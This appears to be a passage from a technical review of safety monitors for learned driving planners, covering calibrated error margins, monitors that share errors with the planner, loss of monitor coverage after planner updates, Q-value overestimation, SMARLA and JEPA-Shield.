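A monitor can measure how wrong its recent predictions were instead of looking for unfamiliar inputs. At each step, the cruise-control filter by Zhou and colleagues predicts the two cars' next state and compares it with their actual state a tenth of a second later. The filter starts with an extra safety margin that covers about 90% of the errors in 500 earlier steps. Every ten steps, it recalculates the 90% margin from the last 100 errors and uses the new value if it is larger.

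The test covered 2,400 simulated drives per method, with a heavier car, a slope, weaker actuators and a car ahead that braked. A drive counted as safe if the gap to the car ahead never fell below 3 m plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds.

| Filter | Safe drives |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Check with one model of the car | 74.4% |
| Eight models and a fixed margin | 88.9% |
| Eight models and a recalibrated margin | 94.3% |
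| Stricter check with the same eight models, no recalibration | 99.0% |

The stricter check works better because it lets the spare gap shrink by at most a fifth per step, so the car starts braking earlier. Recalibration accounts for only part of the 20-point gain over the check with one model, because the number of models also changed. In a smaller test on separate data, a well-chosen fixed margin kept the gap in 162 of 180 drives, compared with 158 for the recalibrated margin. All four vehicle conditions in the main test are among the eight models, so the high scores may not carry over to a car that isn't.

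The experiment also shows that a good average can hide dangerous errors. In one setting, the initial margin covered 97% of single steps in ordinary cruising, yet no 50-second drive stayed within it throughout. The filter's predictor assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed. When that car brakes at 4 m/s², the speed prediction is off by 0.4 m/s after one step, more than four times the initial margin of 0.09. The errors are therefore largest when the filter is most needed. The recalibrated margin rises only after about ten large errors, a second into the braking.

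A plan monitor can't easily recalibrate its verdicts, because the car never drives a rejected plan and nobody finds out whether the rejection was right. The monitor can still compare its forecasts of other road users with where they went, and become more cautious when recent forecasts have been poor.

### A missing or misplaced report

SPARQ also depends on the component that reports missed road users. If that component misses the pedestrian too, SPARQ scores the plan as though the pedestrian were not there. Suppose the component reports 80% of the missed road users that make a plan unsafe. SPARQ flags 91.5% of unsafe plans when the report is perfect, so together they flag $0.80\times0.915=73\%$. Perfect reports would raise this to 91.5%, while a perfect SPARQ would raise it only to 80%.

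A report can also give the wrong position. Chakraborty and colleagues present their heat map as evidence of robustness. They made it by moving an imaginary missed agent around one scene, treating every position as correct. The map doesn't test the effect of a wrong position, a wrong speed, a missing report or a report of an agent that isn't there.

The map could still help to estimate the effect of position errors. An error of two metres does not change the result well inside the area where SPARQ rates the plan as safety-critical, but near the edge it can turn a rejection into an approval. Developers could use many scenes, instead of one, to measure how many realistic reports fall that close to the edge.

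A practical remedy is to score each plan for several possible positions of the missed agent and keep the worst score. With nine positions per plan, a batch of 256 holds 28 plans, so the check should take about as long as before. However, this leaves fewer alternatives for plan repair and causes more false alarms. The developers could also randomly shift the reported positions during training while keeping the correct labels, so that SPARQ learns how much to rely on a reported position.

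### Errors that planner and monitor share

Apart from the missed agent, SPARQ uses the same perceived scene as the planner. Its problem statement assumes that the ego vehicle has accurately estimated the states of all detected vehicles. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to make a four-second left turn across the path of another car 50 m away. Perception estimates the other car's speed at 10 m/s, so it should arrive in five seconds. If its real speed is 15 m/s, it will arrive in 3.3 seconds, before the turn is finished. The planner proposes the turn and SPARQ is likely to approve it, because both use the wrong speed and the message covers only missed agents.

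REDOUBT shares even more with the planner, because its checks use the planner's encoding as input. Reusing the encoding keeps the checks fast, and they add only 3 to 11 ms. But if the encoding leaves out a cyclist, neither check can detect the cyclist. For the same reason, a high confidence value from the planner is weak evidence that the trajectory is safe.

A monitor with its own sensor avoids this problem. It can compare a radar measurement of the oncoming car's speed with the value on the object list, and use the larger speed until the two agree.

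### When a better planner makes the car less safe

A monitor can also become less effective even if it doesn't change. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how well a fixed monitor works as the driving network improves. They trained a network to drive in CARLA by reinforcement learning and saved five versions during training. The monitor used a separate lidar and fixed rules to track objects ahead and trigger emergency braking if the car was about to get too close to one to stop in time.

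Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the recorded driving with the monitor on and let it brake in the last two seconds before each crash. The researchers call the share of crashes the monitor prevented its *coverage*. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
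|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better on its own, but the complete car crashed more often in all four conditions. The additional training had mostly removed errors that the monitor could have corrected, and the remaining errors were harder for the monitor to correct. If $r$ is the planner's own crash rate and $c$ is the monitor's coverage, the car crashes at the rate $r(1-c)$. With twice the vehicles, $r$ fell by 26% while $1-c$ rose by 60%, from 0.25 to 0.40.

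This result suggests that a monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations it handles, may no longer apply after a planner update. Coverage matters because a company can use it to estimate crash rates with far less driving than it would need to observe the crashes. If a planner creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the monitor handles 99% of them, the car should crash once in 100,000 hours. But using the second version's coverage for the fifth would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%.

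Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, not that it is common. Their cars crashed every kilometre or two without the monitor, and all five versions come from one training run. They report no margins of error, and the 4% rise in normal traffic could be due to chance. The loss of coverage is much larger and appears in every condition. In the replay, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, so the study leaves out the harm from unnecessary braking.

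SPARQ carries a risk that fixed rules don't. A new planner may produce plans with shapes missing from SPARQ's training data, so the network could make new errors as well as meet harder cases. Developers should test the planner and monitor together after every update and add the new planner's plans to SPARQ's training set. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the monitor's alarms to train the planner would make the loss of coverage worse. It plausibly would, because the planner would learn to avoid exactly the errors the monitor detects.

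### Overestimated values for rare actions

Critics trained by bootstrapping have a further problem with plans that are rare in the data. Suppose each state offers ten plans, all with a true value of 0, and the network's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to zero, but the highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 too high on average. A backup that takes the maximum passes this error to the state before. With $\gamma=0.95$, the estimates there become $0.95\times1.54=1.46$ too high, before their own random errors are added. If nothing corrects them, the average overestimate $b$ approaches the solution of

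$$b=0.95\,(b+1.54)$$

which is about 29, although every plan is worth nothing.

An agent that learns by driving tries an overrated plan, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. Offline training can't correct the estimate this way because the agent never drives the plan, so the largest errors persist for rare plans. With a risk critic, the problem is underestimation. The policy selects plans with low estimated risk, so the backups favour plans whose risk the network has underestimated, and a monitor that uses this critic lets dangerous plans through.

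SPARQ avoids this feedback loop because its training targets are fixed in advance. Its scores for rare plans can still be wrong, but its developers can generate and label as many such plans as they like, unlike the developers of an offline critic.

### Pessimistic training and several networks

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) counters overestimation by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})$$

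Suppose the recorded action $a_{\text{rec}}$ has a value of 5 and the only alternative, which nobody tried, has a value of 8. The penalty is then 3.05. If training lowers the untried action's value to 2, the penalty falls to 0.05. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) instead avoids evaluating actions that are not in the data.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions that are absent from the training data. If a critic's values estimate risk, this makes untried plans look safer, so designers have to raise the estimated risk of those plans instead. But hard braking and swerving are also rare in recorded driving, so a critic trained this way may reject the manoeuvres that would prevent a collision.

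Conservative training also doesn't make a controller safe under new conditions. Eight of the 12 controllers that Zhou and colleagues tested had learned with CQL or IQL. Without a filter, the 12 controllers collided in a total of 904 of the 2,400 drives. The slopes, heavier cars and braking traffic may have caused most of these collisions, so the figure does not measure overestimation.

Another option is to train several networks from different random starts. Their risk estimates tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. For a common plan, five networks might give estimates between 0.02 and 0.03. For a rare swerve, they might give 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30. With a limit of 0.10, three of these estimates would each allow the swerve, but a monitor that uses the highest estimate rejects it. Using five networks takes five times the computation and does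 not catch errors that all five learned from the same faulty data.

A single network can also output a range of outcomes. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, do this for a taxiing aircraft and a lane-keeping car. Their monitor forecasts a safety measure, such as the distance from the centre line, and raises an alarm based on the unsafe end of the range. If the limit is 5 m, the average forecast is 3.5 m and one forecast in twenty exceeds 5.4 m, a monitor that uses the worst 5% raises an alarm even though the average is within the limit. Predictions were most accurate when the monitor forecast only as far ahead as the system needs to react.

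### Warning signs in an agent's Q-values

Wrong Q-values can still help to predict a failure. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) train a second model to recognise patterns in an agent's Q-values that preceded safety violations in earlier test runs. Their method first groups similar states. It divides the range of Q-values into intervals of width $d$, starting from zero, and puts two states in the same group if their Q-values fall into the same interval for every action. With $d=1$, a state with Q-values of 4.2 and 7.9 is in the same group as one with 4.8 and 7.1, but with $d=0.5$ they are in different groups. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a violation from the groups that occur during a run.

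If an agent repeatedly overrates a certain manoeuvre just before crashing in testing, the inflated values themselves become a warning sign. On three standard reinforcement-learning problems, Zolfagharian and colleagues report accurate predictions with few false alarms about halfway through a run. This timing is measured relative to the length of the run, not in seconds, so it doesn't establish whether a car would still have time to react.

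SMARLA needs a fixed set of actions and an agent that always chooses the same action in the same state. It could work with Noguchi and Yamamoto's critic, which scores a fixed set of trajectories, but few states would have matching scores on all of them unless $d$ was large. SMARLA would also need new test runs after every retraining, because the agent's Q-values change. It also can't distinguish a dangerous state from a safe one with similar Q-values.

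### JEPA-Shield: error margins and a way to stop

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) compared a learned safety score with a more explicit check in simulated parking. Both used the same *world model*, a network that predicts how the camera's view will change during a manoeuvre. In the simpler system, which used the explicit check, another network predicted the clearance to obstacles, and the planner added a large penalty if the predicted clearance was negative.

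JEPA-Shield turns the world model's output into a predicted path and marks the unsafe areas in the current image. It then widens the path by a margin calibrated on 1,000 held-out manoeuvres. The calibration uses the largest error along each path, so the 95% level covers the whole manoeuvre, whereas in FORCE-OPT it covers each step separately. Finally, the shield checks the plan step by step and keeps only the part after which the vehicle could still stop safely.

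Each figure below comes from 96 trials.

| Task | Learned score: unsafe | Learned score: parked | JEPA-Shield: unsafe | JEPA-Shield: parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 29.2% | 0% | 84.4% |
| Lorry with trailer | 41.7% | 35.4% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 12.5% | 57.3% | 0% | 99.0% |

Removing the shield but keeping the path prediction left 34.4% of the trailer trials unsafe. Keeping the shield but removing the error margin brought back some unsafe trials in the first two tasks and lowered success in all three. These results support checking the predicted path against physical limits, with an error margin, over relying on one predicted number. They don't support fixed rules over learning, because JEPA-Shield also relies on learned predictions.

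With no violations in 288 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. The published guarantee also depends on strong assumptions that the obstacles stand still, the vehicle starts with a safe way to stop, and the marked unsafe areas are not too small. The calibration doesn't cover errors in marking those areas, so JEPA-Shield would fail if a pedestrian were unmarked, just as SPARQ fails when a report is missing. The calibration also used recorded manoeuvres, while the planner selects its own from hundreds of candidates, and prediction errors may be larger for the ones it selects.

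Parking is an easy case for a fallback that stops the vehicle. Kim and colleagues limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, and a vehicle moving that slowly stops within a fraction of a metre. On a motorway, the shield would have to predict the road and traffic over the entire braking distance.

### A simple check beside the learned one

A simple check is worth keeping because engineers can examine all of its rules, test it thoroughly and give it separate sensors, and because it doesn't change when someone retrains a network. If the learned monitor misses 8.5% of dangers, the simple check misses 25%, and their errors are independent, only 2.1% of dangers will get past both. In the worst case, the simple check misses every danger the learned monitor misses, and the combined rate stays at 8.5%. Using different inputs and methods makes the lower rate more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

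Chakraborty and colleagues object that checks based on worst-case assumptions can reject every available plan and bring the car to a halt. Their own comparison and the FORCE-OPT tests support the objection for checks that allow for anything a road user could do over several seconds, but it is less convincing for narrower tasks. In the cruise-control test, the stricter fixed check was much safer than the recalibrated filter and intervened only slightly more, changing about 8% of the commands compared with 6.6%. It also made the driving less jerky, though it took longer to compute. However, following one car in a lane is a far simpler problem than handling a city junction.

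A narrow check can also raise false alarms. The lidar monitor of Terrosi and colleagues did so in 0.4% to 1.0% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds if each lasts one frame, which is far too often for emergency braking. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable warnings, because the cars drove badly and the study counted every alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false.

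It is better to give the two checks different tasks. The learned score can compare plans several seconds ahead, where its errors do little harm if the car responds by choosing another plan or slowing gently. The simple check should cover only the distance the car needs to stop, use its own sensor, and be able to brake whatever the learned score is. A check this narrow rejects few plans that a careful driver would accept, and it still brakes when a plan that leads straight into an obstacle has passed the learned check.
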